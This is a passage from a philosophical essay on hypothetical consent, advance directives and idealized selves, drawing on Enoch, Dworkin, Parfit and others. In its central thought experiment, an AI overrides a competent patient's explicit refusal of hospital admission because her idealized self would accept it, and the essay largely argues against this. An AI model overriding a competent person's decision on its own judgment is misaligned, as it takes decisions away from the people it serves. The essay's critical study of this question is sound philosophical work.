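| She is the best judge of her interests | Yes, but less so as it gets older | Only if the surrogate can tell what she would choose | Yes, if the AI computes correctly |
| She is responsible for the choice | Yes | No | No |
| Deciding for herself is good in itself | Yes, for the decision she made when well | Nobody has shown this | No, and overriding a competent refusal takes the good away |
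| She has the authority to demand respect for it | Yes, if a demand can outlast her capacity | No | No, and in the refusing case she demands the opposite |

The case for enforcing the signed directive is weaker than its defenders might like. The patient's feelings are a reason against enforcing it, since she is resisting admission because she doesn't want to go. She also won't learn much about making decisions while staff are overriding her. Darwall's reason is uncertain as well. The patient had the authority to make demands when she signed, but she has since lost it and now wants the opposite. If a demand lapses when the person loses the capacity behind it, Darwall's reason doesn't make the contract binding. But we follow wills after the people who wrote them have lost every capacity they had, which suggests that a demand can survive that loss.

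Defenders of actual choice do better to argue that some reasons for letting people choose depend on something the patient did than to claim that all of them apply to a directive. She made a decision, she can answer for it, and she addressed it to her doctors. None of this is true of a hypothetical idealized self, however wise we imagine it to be.

### Whether respect comes in degrees

Supporters of preference predictors reply instead that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. In their original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues write that one way for a surrogate to respect a patient's autonomy is simply to "get the right answer", meaning the treatment she would choose. They note that other writers also care how the surrogate reaches that answer. On one such view, a prediction should use only information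 that the patient would consider relevant to her preferences, or at least wouldn't reject.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, thinks that both the answer and the method miss the point, because delivering the right treatment isn't the same as respecting autonomy. He also argues that extending a patient's agency beyond the decisions she makes herself causes problems in ordinary medicine. In his example, if acting on someone's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it.

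In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that this doesn't follow. A competent patient's current choices have priority, and deceiving him undermines them. When a patient can't choose and left no directive, a decision based on the values she held when competent shows her more respect than one based only on what others think is best for her, though less than following her own choice would.

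They add that directives can't cover every situation, and that Annoni's standard of explicit, specific, first-person consent would condemn practices that almost everyone accepts. These include storing and using tissue for research under broad consent, renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions, and treating unconscious patients in emergencies.

These examples show that consent can be general, but not that it can be hypothetical. Tissue donors, people who write directives, and most patients with a repeat prescription have agreed to something, though not in detail. The unconscious patient has agreed to nothing, but doctors can justify treating her by the danger she is in, without supposing that she authorized it.

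Broström and Johansson consider whether substituted judgment protects a diluted form of autonomy. They point out that a small change can destroy a value instead of reducing it, as when singing goes slightly out of tune and becomes unbearable. Likewise, a choice may be valuable in the relevant way only if someone actually made it, in which case a hypothetical choice has none of that value. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think anyone who believes in the diluted form needs to argue for it.

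I would not expect that to satisfy everyone.

 

A surrogate who refuses a blood transfusion for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness seems to respect her more than one who accepts it because transfusions save lives, even if she never wrote anything down. Earp and colleagues are right about cases like this. But respecting a person more isn't the same as having her permission. A man who sorts his late sister's papers the way she liked them respects her wishes more than if he threw them in a box, though how he treats the papers doesn't show whether she allowed him to read her diary.

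The spectrum also doesn't support overriding the patient in the refusing case. Earp and colleagues say they don't want predictions to override people who can still decide for themselves.

In their 2026 paper, however, Earp and colleagues bring the predictor closer to an idealized self. A critic had asked whether it should predict the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. They prefer the second, because what she would choose might reflect irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from consenting to intravenous drugs while she had capacity. They don't think this fear should now rule the drugs out.

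That seems medically sensible, but it is no longer substituted judgment in the usual sense. If she briefly regained capacity but was still afraid, she might well refuse the drip. The surrogate would then be following neither a choice she made nor one she would make. Respecting her former autonomy would have to mean acting on her deeper commitments, which Enoch distinguishes from leaving her the final say.

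### Deciding as she would have, without her permission

Doctors still have to do something for patients who left no instructions. Broström and Johansson don't want to abolish substituted judgment, and they sketch three other ways to justify it.

Asking what a patient would have chosen might help promote her interests. Surrogates who ask what is best for someone tend to answer with their own values or society's, and asking what she would have chosen forces them to think about her in particular. It might also be a way of honouring her. When a family picks a hymn for a funeral because the dead woman would have liked it, they are showing that they knew who she was, not protecting her right to run her own funeral. Or the reason for asking might come from the nature of personal relationships, since people who have been close to someone don't start treating her as an object when she loses capacity.

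On any of these accounts, the surrogate may not need to identify the exact decision the patient would have made. It might be enough to have good reason to think she would have made the decision, or just to avoid decisions she would never have made. Annoni likewise defends predictors as a way to honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on surrogates, without appealing to autonomy.

The hospital in the unsigned case can use all of this, but the staff who admit the patient have to justify the decision themselves and answer for it if it goes wrong.

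But honouring someone is a poor reason to follow her idealized self. A family wouldn't honour her by choosing the hymn she would have liked if she'd had better taste in music. In the refusing case, the patient is also well and has just told everyone what she wants.

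## The view that an imagined choice can show respect but not settle who decides

Someone can agree that a hypothetical choice never gives anyone permission and still think it matters what an unconscious patient would have said. Suppose two women arrive at an emergency room unconscious, and both will die without a blood transfusion. One would gladly accept it, but the other is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Neither has consented, and survival would be equally good for both. Yet giving blood to the Christian Scientist seems more troubling.

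Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, treats this pair as a reason not to dismiss hypothetical consent. He isn't sure the doctor must withhold the blood from the Christian Scientist, but he is sure there is some moral difference between the two cases. He also thinks Dworkin is right that hypothetical consent is no consent at all, at least for one of the purposes that consent serves. To defend both views, he must first answer an argument that hypothetical consent never matters morally.

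### The transitivity argument

Why would the first woman accept the blood? Presumably she wants to go on living, and there are people and projects she cares about. Those already look like good enough reasons to treat her, and the fact that she would have consented seems to be a by-product of them. Enoch turns this suspicion into what he calls the transitivity argument. For the transfusion, it goes like this:

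1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent to it because of certain underlying reasons.
3. "Because" is transitive, so if A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

To deny premise 2, we would have to claim that she would consent for no reason at all, which Enoch finds especially implausible. We could have asked about infinitely many hypothetical situations, and we chose the one where she is awake because she would then respond to the considerations that matter.

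Premise 3 could fail if "because" changes its meaning. Suppose she would accept the blood only because of a superstition about the number on her hospital bed. The superstition would cause her consent but wouldn't justify anything, so it couldn't make the transfusion permissible. Enoch mostly sets such cases aside and considers people who would consent for good reasons.

In his own reply, he accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He compares it with explanation in science. Biological facts depend on chemical facts, which depend on physical facts, but nobody concludes that chemistry explains nothing in biology. A substance may affect an organism because it dissolves in water, and any of several physical structures could have made it soluble. Its solubility then explains the effect better than its particular structure does, because the other structures would have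 had the same effect. Philosophers call such a property multiply realizable.

Consent can be multiply realizable too. The patient might accept blood because she fears death, because she loves life, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not when she would have refused, then the fact that she would have consented makes the difference. Actual consent works roughly this way, since a patient's signature usually counts whatever her reasons for signing.

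The reply shows only that the transitivity argument is inconclusive. Enoch doesn't claim that it proves hypothetical consent matters, and anyone who relies on a particular kind of hypothetical consent has to show that the reply works for that kind.

### When the condition is perfect reflection

The reply works well for conditions like "had she been conscious" or "had he been well informed". If a man would have stayed off a bridge after learning that it was unstable, we don't care why. Enoch concedes that the reply is weaker when the condition is "had he been rational". Asking what someone would consent to if he were rational may amount to asking what he has good reason to consent to, and then those reasons, rather than the hypothetical consent, would provide the justification.

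This is a problem for an idealized self defined by perfect reflection. Suppose the AI in the refusing case reported that the patient's idealized self would accept admission to annoy her sister. We would probably conclude that the AI hadn't finished idealizing her. But if the real patient accepted admission to annoy her sister, the hospital would have her consent. We accept the idealized self's answer only when we think it rests on good reasons, so those reasons, rather than the answer itself, have to justify the admission.

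Enoch exempts from his concession a purely instrumental idea of rationality, which holds that being rational just means choosing effective means to your ends, whatever they are. An idealized patient who kept all her ends and merely pursued them better could accept admission for many different reasons, and we wouldn't need to approve of them. Enoch also says the reply might survive if what matters is that she would have some good reason or other. But besides improving her choice of means, the AI in the refusing case removes her concern about what her colleagues will say, and it needs some standard for deciding that this concern shouldn't count.

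### The idealized self as evidence of a person's good

Even if the transitivity argument succeeds, hypothetical consent can still be evidence. Some Christians ask what Jesus would do. Enoch points out that they may treat the answer as an excellent guide to what is right without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Similarly, an idealized self could be a guide to what is good for a person.

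Philosophers already have a family of theories along these lines. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, introduces them through simpler theories that fail. What is good for you can't be whatever you want, since you may want to drink from a glass that you don't know contains bleach. It can't be whatever you would want if you were fully informed, either. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up.

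An ideal-advisor theory avoids this by having the better-informed version of a person advise the real one. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The advisor knows when the film starts but also knows that you don't, so she would want you to look it up.

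crazy88 and the co-author think extrapolated volition has a more modest job than these theories. Railton was saying what a person's good *is*, so a single clear counterexample would be a serious problem for him. Extrapolating one person's volition is supposed to help an AI find out what is good for her, and a method of finding something out can be useful even if it sometimes goes wrong.

The difference affects how serious a well-known set of objections is. The philosopher David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a person's outlook changes, so her idealized selves at different times may give conflicting advice. He also argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one may impair your judgment of another. An idealized self might avoid this by living each life in turn, forgetting it, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from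 a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive her mad. Finally, an idealized self who had known something close to perfection might decide that her limited real self would be better off dead.

The LessWrong post replies with a parliament of idealized selves, which start from different times in the person's life, develop in different ways, and then vote and trade with one another. The AI can then combine conflicting advice without any advisor having to live several lives and forget them. The post admits that the parliament may not answer the worry about being better off dead, and that none of its members will have the experience to compare every possible life. A commenter suggests that the gloomy advisor treats ordinary life as a loss compared with her own, and that an AI could correct for this by having her judge each outcome by how the real person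 would experience it.

The AI in the hospital example makes no mistakes, so these objections don't apply to it. A more basic difficulty remains when someone's actual and rational preferences conflict, because satisfying the rational one may not benefit her. The Swedish philosopher Egonsson (2006), in *Hypotetiska preferenser* ("Hypothetical preferences"), imagines that your daughter loves hard rock and wants a record of it for her birthday. You have good reason to think she would get deeper pleasure from classical music if she gave it a chance, but you know she won't. If you buy the classical record, you satisfy the preference she would have if she were fully informed, but she never plays it, so it's hard to see how this makes her life better.

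An advisor seems to help here, because she would know that the record was going to sit on the shelf. Egonsson considers the philosopher Michael Smith's version of this idea. In Smith's example, a man has just been humiliated in a squash match and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of him would go over and shake hands. But that rational version would advise the furious man to smile and leave the court quickly, since he can't trust himself to go near his opponent.

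Smith's model gives the right answer in the squash player's case, but Egonsson doubts that it does so for the daughter's birthday. Her rational self, having heard the best music with perfectly trained ears, might prefer that she be frustrated rather than enjoy hard rock, just as some people say they would rather be bored than entertained by bad television. Or her rational self might advise her to learn to like Schubert. That is good advice, but she will ignore it. We could ask what her rational self would say to a daughter who was willing to listen, but that daughter is also hypothetical.

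Connie Rosati adds a condition to stop the advisor from becoming a stranger. What the advisor cares about must also matter to the real person in ordinary good conditions, such as being awake, sober and able to think clearly. Egonsson replies that if your daughter's friends listen only to hard rock, she may be under so much pressure from the group that she fails even these conditions. You would then be disappointing her because of what two hypothetical people think, the advisor and the daughter she would be in good conditions, rather than what she thinks herself. He doesn't claim the problem is insoluble, and he thinks it may be smaller for Smith and Rosati than for older theories.

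Hospital admission differs from the classical record because it can help a patient who never comes to want it. By stipulation, it would help the patient in the refusing case. But an AI that followed idealized selves more generally would give people many things that, like the record, don't help them unless they come to want them. It might arrange a career someone would love if she were more patient, or move her to a city she would appreciate if she were less shy.

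When admission would benefit the patient, an AI that admits her for that reason is acting out of benevolence. It uses what her idealized self would say as part of its evidence that she would benefit. Precedents about consent can't justify admitting her on these grounds, so the AI's defenders have to justify paternalism towards a competent adult.

Wennberg (2003) notes in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent* that arguments from hypothetical consent have drawn a lot of attention in writing on medical paternalism. These arguments can't do much to justify paternalism if hypothetical consent is merely evidence of benefit, since knowing that hospital admission would help a patient doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. Yudkowsky's argument about Fred and the genie is a better model for defending paternalism, because it depends on how terrible the result would be if the genie obeyed.

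### The Christian Scientist and the fear of needles

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent is sometimes more than evidence of benefit. The Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal can't be evidence that the transfusion would be bad for her, since it is stipulated that surviving would be good for her. To see what else her refusal could show, he compares her with a man who would also refuse the transfusion, but only because he is anxious about needles. He considers a conscious and an unconscious version of each, and adds a fifth patient who is unconscious and would gladly accept.

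Enoch thinks a doctor may give blood to the unconscious patient who would accept it and to the unconscious anxious patient. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that it is worse to transfuse the Christian Scientist than the anxious patient, whether both are conscious or both are unconscious.

Several obvious explanations of the difference between the two cases fail. We can't say that the unconscious anxious patient would have consented, because he wouldn't have. We can't appeal to what they would want if they were rational, because we can stipulate that he would then lose his fear and she would lose her faith. Their later feelings don't explain the difference either, because she might be as happy as he is when she wakes up. Her religion might forbid her to accept blood but not teach that it is bad to have received it. Enoch thinks that treating her would still be more troubling.

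Enoch's explanation is that the two patients relate differently to their reasons for refusing. The anxious man may regard his fear as something that happens to him and wish he didn't have it, whereas the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith. Enoch makes this more precise with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that we have desires about our own desires. Both patients want to avoid the transfusion, perhaps equally strongly, but she also wants to have that desire and act on it, while he would like to be rid of his. Giving her blood is therefore an assault on her self in a way that giving him blood isn't.

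This also explains why it matters so much whether the anxious man is awake. If he faints, nobody has to hold him down, and Enoch thinks the main problem with treating him is gone. The Christian Scientist, however, still has her commitment even if she faints.

The patients' deep commitments now seem to provide the explanation, so hypothetical consent may again seem unnecessary. Enoch replies that hypothetical consent and deep commitments are very close. A doctor has the same reason to hold back whether the patient is a Christian Scientist or a Jehovah's Witness, and he needn't think that either religion is true. His reason is that the commitment is deep and that it is hers. So this explanation, like the reply to the transitivity argument, doesn't depend on which reasons she has.

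### The salt

Deep commitments don't explain every offence against autonomy. In Enoch's next example, his daughter sometimes withholds the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, explaining that he understands the risk, that it's his body, and that he would like the salt. If she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments depends on having it.

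The daughter has taken away his final say over his own food. Enoch calls this part of autonomy *sovereignty*. He calls the part at stake for the Christian Scientist *nonalienation*, which means living by your own deep commitments. Standard definitions don't always separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy is generally understood as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are your own, rather than products of manipulation or distortion. This definition is closer to nonalienation, and it doesn't readily explain what the daughter does wrong, since she isn't manipulating anyone.

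For Enoch, whether something hypothetical can replace the real thing depends on why we wanted the real thing. We want water because we are thirsty, and hypothetical water doesn't quench thirst. Actual consent sometimes matters because we don't want to force someone into a life she can't recognize as her own. Hypothetical consent can help with that, provided the choice she would make under the hypothetical conditions reflects what she identifies with and excludes what she doesn't.

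But consent also matters because some decisions are hers, and there hypothetical consent does nothing. If the salt is Enoch's decision and he has decided, it is irrelevant that he would have decided differently in other circumstances. He thinks the same about sex. When a woman has said no, we can't make sex with her permissible by saying that she would have consented if she had been less tired or less shy. (He reaches a similar verdict about political authority.)

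The table shows which of the two values a transfusion would offend against for each of his patients.

| Patient | Sovereignty | Nonalienation |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious anxious patient | Yes | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes |
| Unconscious anxious patient | No | No |
| Unconscious patient who would accept | No | No |

### Overriding incapacity and overriding a refusal

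The patient in the signed case used her sovereignty while she was well. If a decision can outlast the capacity to make it, the hospital is carrying out her own decision. Nonalienation also supports admission if she thinks of her manic refusals the way the anxious man thinks of his fear. This second argument would be weaker if she identified with the person she becomes during an episode, but she would still have signed the contract.

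In the unsigned case, there is no competent decision to respect, so someone else has to decide. Even leaving the patient at home is a decision by the staff. Hypothetical consent is most useful here, because the staff can use it to work out which option fits the life she has been trying to lead without setting aside anything she decided with capacity.

Her case is still harder than that of the unconscious anxious patient, because she is awake and resisting. Enoch's examples don't include a conscious patient who clearly lacks capacity, so we have to extend his view to cover her. The natural extension is that her objection doesn't settle the matter but does count against using force, since holding someone down is part of why treating the conscious anxious patient is troubling.

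The patient in the refusing case can decide and has decided, so admitting her takes that decision away from her. In the unsigned case, the staff make a decision that the patient can't make. The refusing patient is in the same position as Enoch at the dinner table. The AI may be right that her idealized self would accept admission, just as Enoch's daughter may be right that he would skip the salt if he thought harder about his heart.

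Nonalienation may not support the AI either. If the patient wishes she cared less about her colleagues' opinions, then her concern is like the fear of needles, and the AI has removed something she doesn't identify with. Yudkowsky's Fred is a similar case, because he believes that hatred never justifies killing. But if her standing at work is central to how she sees herself, the AI has removed a deep commitment, and admitting her would violate both values.

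The AI may also be asking the patient's idealized self the wrong question. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. For cases like this, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal advisor would want done to the person as she actually is. So the AI should ask whether the idealized patient would want the hospital to admit her real self despite her real self's refusal, not only whether the idealized patient would accept admission. She might well say no and hope that her real self changes her mind.

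This doesn't show that overriding a competent refusal is always wrong. Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may transfuse the conscious anxious patient, who will die otherwise, so he evidently thinks that a strong enough reason might outweigh sovereignty. But he argues that a doctor who does so can't claim to be respecting the man's sovereignty. Much less is at stake in the refusing case.

Most people an AI would serve are more like the patient in the refusing case than the one in the unsigned case. Fred has capacity when he asks for box A, and so does the friend who asks for orange juice. Extrapolated volition makes a practical difference only when it departs from what people ask for. Once the AI has told people any facts they were missing, the remaining disagreements will mostly be with competent people, and hypothetical consent is weakest as a reason for overriding their refusals.

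### Whether the two values really come apart

One awkward case for Enoch's division is a Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but weak-willed. Faced with death, he gives in and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctor should clearly give it to him, but isn't sure whether this is because of the man's sovereignty or because staying alive is so valuable. If the man is unconscious but would have given in, Enoch finds the case much less clear, and he suspects that both the man's deep commitment and his hypothetical consent matter.

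Supporters of the idealized self should find the conscious version uncomfortable. Idealization is supposed to give a person better self-control. If it leaves this man's faith in place, his idealized self would refuse the blood, and an AI that followed that self would let him die while he asked for help. Supporters can avoid this result by saying that a fully informed version of him would lose his faith. But then the AI would be following someone who doesn't share the man's deepest commitment, and they could no longer appeal to nonalienation.

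A more serious difficulty is that sovereignty itself may require some idealization. Enoch imagines a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. If a copyist corrects the note, he arguably respects her decision about how the piece should go, even though he departs from what she wrote. Supporters could say that Fred's request for box A is a similar mistake, because he had decided to get the diamond. They could add that the patient in the refusing case decided long ago to protect her job and her savings, so her refusal is a mistake in carrying out her own plan.

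Enoch accepts that sovereignty may call for gentle idealization, but he thinks it no longer does once the composer objects. If she is there and insists that the note is right, we can argue with her. We might even change the score out of loyalty to the musical commitments she seems to be betraying, but we can't plausibly say that doing so respects her sovereignty. The same point applies to the patient in the refusing case, who is also there and has explained that she doesn't want to go.

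This answer works for her, but it leaves open what to do when the person isn't present. Suppose the composer has gone home, and the copyist knows she would defend the note at first but give it up after an hour's argument. It isn't obvious whether correcting it would respect her sovereignty. A reasonable test is whether the correction carries out a decision she has already made. If the note is a slip of the pen, it does. If she would first have to be talked into a different idea of the piece, she hasn't made the new decision yet, and the copyist should telephone her. An AI that serves a living, competent person can nearly always ask them.

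Enoch also leaves open whether sovereignty matters in its own right. He allows that nonalienation might be more basic, and that sovereignty might matter only because people who have the last say usually live more in keeping with their commitments. If so, an AI that understood someone's commitments better than she did would remove the main reason for leaving decisions to her. The salt example seems to count against this view of sovereignty, since the daughter does something wrong even though her father's commitments aren't at stake. Supporters could reply that we object to her only because we are used to relatives who interfere and are often mistaken.

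Enoch's later article *How nudging upsets autonomy* suggests another reason to care who decides. A nudge steers people by changing how they encounter their options, as when a canteen manager puts the fruit at eye level. Enoch argues that a nudge needn't violate sovereignty or nonalienation, since the customer can still choose cake and the fruit may suit her deeper commitments. But he thinks it damages the connection between sovereignty and nonalienation, because her having the last say no longer explains why she lives by her commitments. He compares this with virtue epistemology, which holds that it matters whether someone reached the truth through her own ability or by luck.

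If he is right, even an AI that never made a mistake would take something from the patient by admitting her. Her life might go the way she deeply wants, but not because she chose it. She might think that loss is small compared with keeping her job this time, and if she does, she can agree to be admitted.

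## Whether the idealized self is the same person

The comparison with advance directives assumes that the woman who signs one is the same person her doctors later treat. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt this when illness has greatly changed someone. If they are right, a directive is one person's instruction about another person's body. An idealized self raises a similar doubt, since she may disagree with the patient only because she is a different person.

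### Dementia and the signer

The doubt about directives comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He held that being the same person over time consists in psychological continuity, or overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. On his view, these chains make you the same person as the child who went to your primary school, and no soul or other deep fact is involved.

In the 1980s the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser used this view to argue against advance directives. Severe dementia can destroy most of the links between a patient and the person who signed the directive. If it destroys enough of them, the patient is someone new, who never refused treatment. Nobody may refuse life-saving treatment for a stranger, so on this argument doctors should look to the patient's present interests. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) conclude, more narrowly, that prior wishes may become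 obsolete when illness has greatly changed someone's psychology and she can't regain her autonomy.

Psychological distance doesn't always favour the later self, though. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants, but he fears that age will make him conservative. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her, and she may feel that the young man she promised is gone and that this older one can't release her. The break between the two selves makes the promise harder to cancel. An advance directive is different because it concerns what doctors do to the later person's own body.

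The challenge is much weaker in the signed case than in dementia. A patient in a manic episode can usually remember signing her contract, and the episode ends. Jessica, for instance, endorsed her document again once she was well. Even for dementia, few people accept everything that would follow if the patient were a new person. She would have no claim to the signer's house or pension, and the signer's husband would be a widower.

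### Margo's two kinds of interest

*Advance Directives* recounts how the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik, as a medical student, met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She couldn't remember what she did from day to day, but she seemed very happy. Ronald Dworkin made her the standard example by adding an advance directive. Suppose that Margo, while competent, had refused all life-saving treatment if she ever developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

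Dworkin doesn't think dementia has made her a new person. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he says we can consider someone like her as she is now, or in light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. He later distinguished two kinds of interest. Her *experiential* interests are in enjoying herself and avoiding pain. Her *critical* interests are in living the kind of life she thinks is good, and they can suffer without her noticing, as when someone who cares about being a good father never learns that his children despise him.

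The antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests. According to Dworkin, she can no longer form critical interests, but the ones she formed earlier are still hers, and following the directive would serve them. He adds that following it respects her autonomy, since choices matter because they let people shape their lives according to their own character. On that view, a choice can deserve respect even if the person who made it was a poor judge of her own interests, which counts against premise 2 of the argument from precedent.

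Judging someone's interests by her life as a whole is risky when she has left no instructions. Dworkin imagines a demented patient who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family. We may think people lead better lives when they aren't a burden, and ask whether refusing him the care would be in his interests overall. But he has said nothing about burdens, so we would be judging his life by our own standard. Margo's doctors can at least learn her standard from her directive.

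Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, agrees with much of Dworkin's argument but disputes his claim that patients with dementia can't form critical interests. On her account, you value something if you think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. That doesn't require understanding your life as a whole, so a patient may keep the capacity to value long after her memory has failed. A man who gets lost on his own street might still think it important to be useful, and feel ashamed when he isn't. He would need others to find him something useful to do, but the value would be his own, and helping him live by it would respect his autonomy.

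*Advance decisions in dementia* defends a weaker claim for such patients. They get a sense of liberty from doing as they like, and that gives them some right to decide for themselves now. Whether Margo's directive should prevail therefore depends partly on facts about her. If she only enjoys her days, Dworkin has a good case. If she has come to value something about her present life, her old critical interests compete with new ones, even though she has been the same person throughout.

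### Directives as contracts

Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, tries to keep directives binding while accepting that psychological continuity can break. She argues that medical care has the structure of a contract. A doctor offers treatment, the patient accepts or declines it, and both sides benefit. A directive settles some of the terms in advance. Life insurance contracts still hold after the policyholder dies and their psychology has ended altogether, so it isn't obvious why dementia should cancel a contract.

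One objection is that a promise needs someone to accept it, and the patient with dementia can't. Dowie replies that she negotiated the terms while she had capacity. But that reply works only if she was entitled to negotiate for the person she would become. A life insurance policy obliges the insurer to pay the beneficiary, but it doesn't let anyone withhold the beneficiary's antibiotics. Likewise, if the patient with dementia were a third party, the signer and the doctor couldn't agree to let her die.

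Dowie recognizes that a contract may not bind if the person who enters it isn't the person to whom it applies. She answers that the patient is still socially and legally the signer, even without psychological continuity. The patient has the same body, an immigration officer would still match her face to her passport, and her husband is still married to her. Dowie draws on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who thinks that living a person's life involves having a place among other people and their institutions. So on Dowie's account, a directive can still bind after psychological continuity is lost, but it depends on another kind of identity.

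In *Advance Care Planning*, Jecker relies less on identity. She proposes that prior wishes sometimes have force because of a special relationship between the person who had capacity and the person who now lacks it.

Neither proposal extends easily to an idealized self, who has never made an agreement or had a relationship with anyone. Dowie's rule for conflicts also counts against the AI in the refusing case. She gives priority to the most recent self who has capacity, because that self knows the current options and will have to live with the result. Similarly, on her view, the nobleman's wife has good reason to keep her original promise if he changed his mind only when dementia set in, but the two of them can agree to cancel it if he changed his mind earlier, while he was well.

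### Whether one mind could compare every life

Whatever we think of Margo, an actual person signed her directive. By contrast, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubt that a fully informed self could exist even in principle.

A fully informed self would have to know what each of a person's possible lives is like from the inside to say which is best for her. Rosati asks how we could compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life that develops the intellect with one that develops empathy, when each would change what we love and hate. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts such choices with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves your tastes unchanged. If you choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute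 obtuseness", you are also choosing which sensibilities to keep. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Letting the idealized self live each life in turn and then forget it leads to the problems that crazy88 and a co-author wanted their parliament to avoid. Sobel also worries more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations full information removes help shape our capacity to value anything. A mother might not love her son in the same way if she could remember raising ten thousand other children.

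Defenders can lower the standard for the idealized adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer gwern, points out that Sobel's argument needs an adviser who never makes a mistake. If we allow her some errors, she can manage without complete information, as we do when we decide for ourselves. It also describes two replies from academic theses. Stephen Campbell suggests that she compare lives in pairs and settle for a rough ranking. Anton Tupa argues that she could judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

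Norlin's solution is to give the adviser everything the real person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. He thinks Rosati herself might accept such a theory. Sobel, too, later found a use for idealizing. He argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the point of giving someone more information and experience is to show her what her options would really be like. You may have no desire for pineapple because you have never tasted it, and still be better off for eating some.

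These replies seem good enough for small decisions. In the refusing case, the adviser only has to compare a short stay in hospital with the risk of another episode, which doesn't require her to experience many different lives. But the patient has had episodes before and has listened to the AI's reasons, so she is fairly well informed about both options. An adviser who knew only what the patient is capable of knowing might well refuse too. The objections are more serious when an AI wants to choose someone's religion or career, because that person has much less experience to go on.

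### Whether the adviser still speaks for her

Suppose a fully informed self is possible. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that people find her wants important because they are supposed to be the person's own, however unlikely the circumstances we imagine. Rosati questions whether they still are. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes a passage in which Rosati says that a person might object that her fully informed self is "not really her".

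Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her idealized self needs empathy that she lacks, and that empathy may lead it to want her to be more tactful. But the woman may care no more about what it wants than someone who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

The usual reply, from Railton, is that the idealized self says what she would want for the actual person, not for herself. Shemmer discusses an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to prove theorems. That longing tells us little about what would be good for the labourer. But if we ask what the informed self wants the labourer to want, the answer need not include proving theorems.

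This improves the advice, but Shemmer notes that it relies on the adviser's good will. If the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we would suspect him of cruelty before we concluded that hard work was good for the labourer. Defining a person's good as what a benevolent adviser would want is circular, because being benevolent already means trying to promote that person's good. An AI that only had to estimate a person's good could accept this circularity, but it would still need standards for turning the adviser's own wants into advice.

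The reply also makes the adviser less like the person she advises. She has to set aside her own preferences and ask what would suit someone with different tastes and abilities. A good friend does the same, and you can turn down a friend's advice even when it is excellent.

Shemmer proposes a limit that fits this picture. The adviser should give only advice that she could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has reason to trust. Otherwise the advice becomes an imposition. He imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and says it would be unreasonable for the actual person to follow that self's advice. The AI's recommendation in the refusing case might pass Shemmer's test, since a doctor the patient trusts could find it reasonable, but passing would show only that the advice was reasonable.

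Shemmer also reports that Rosati softens her objection by not requiring the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The informed self can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed point of view. So if the patient asked an AI what she would want after thinking properly about her past episodes, its answer could carry weight with her. But in the refusing case, she hasn't asked for her idealized self's decision.

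Beaulieu's master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the informed self more directly by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the patient wishes she were braver about gossip at work, the judgments of a braver version of her reflect something she already cares about. This defence doesn't apply to a patient who has no such wish.

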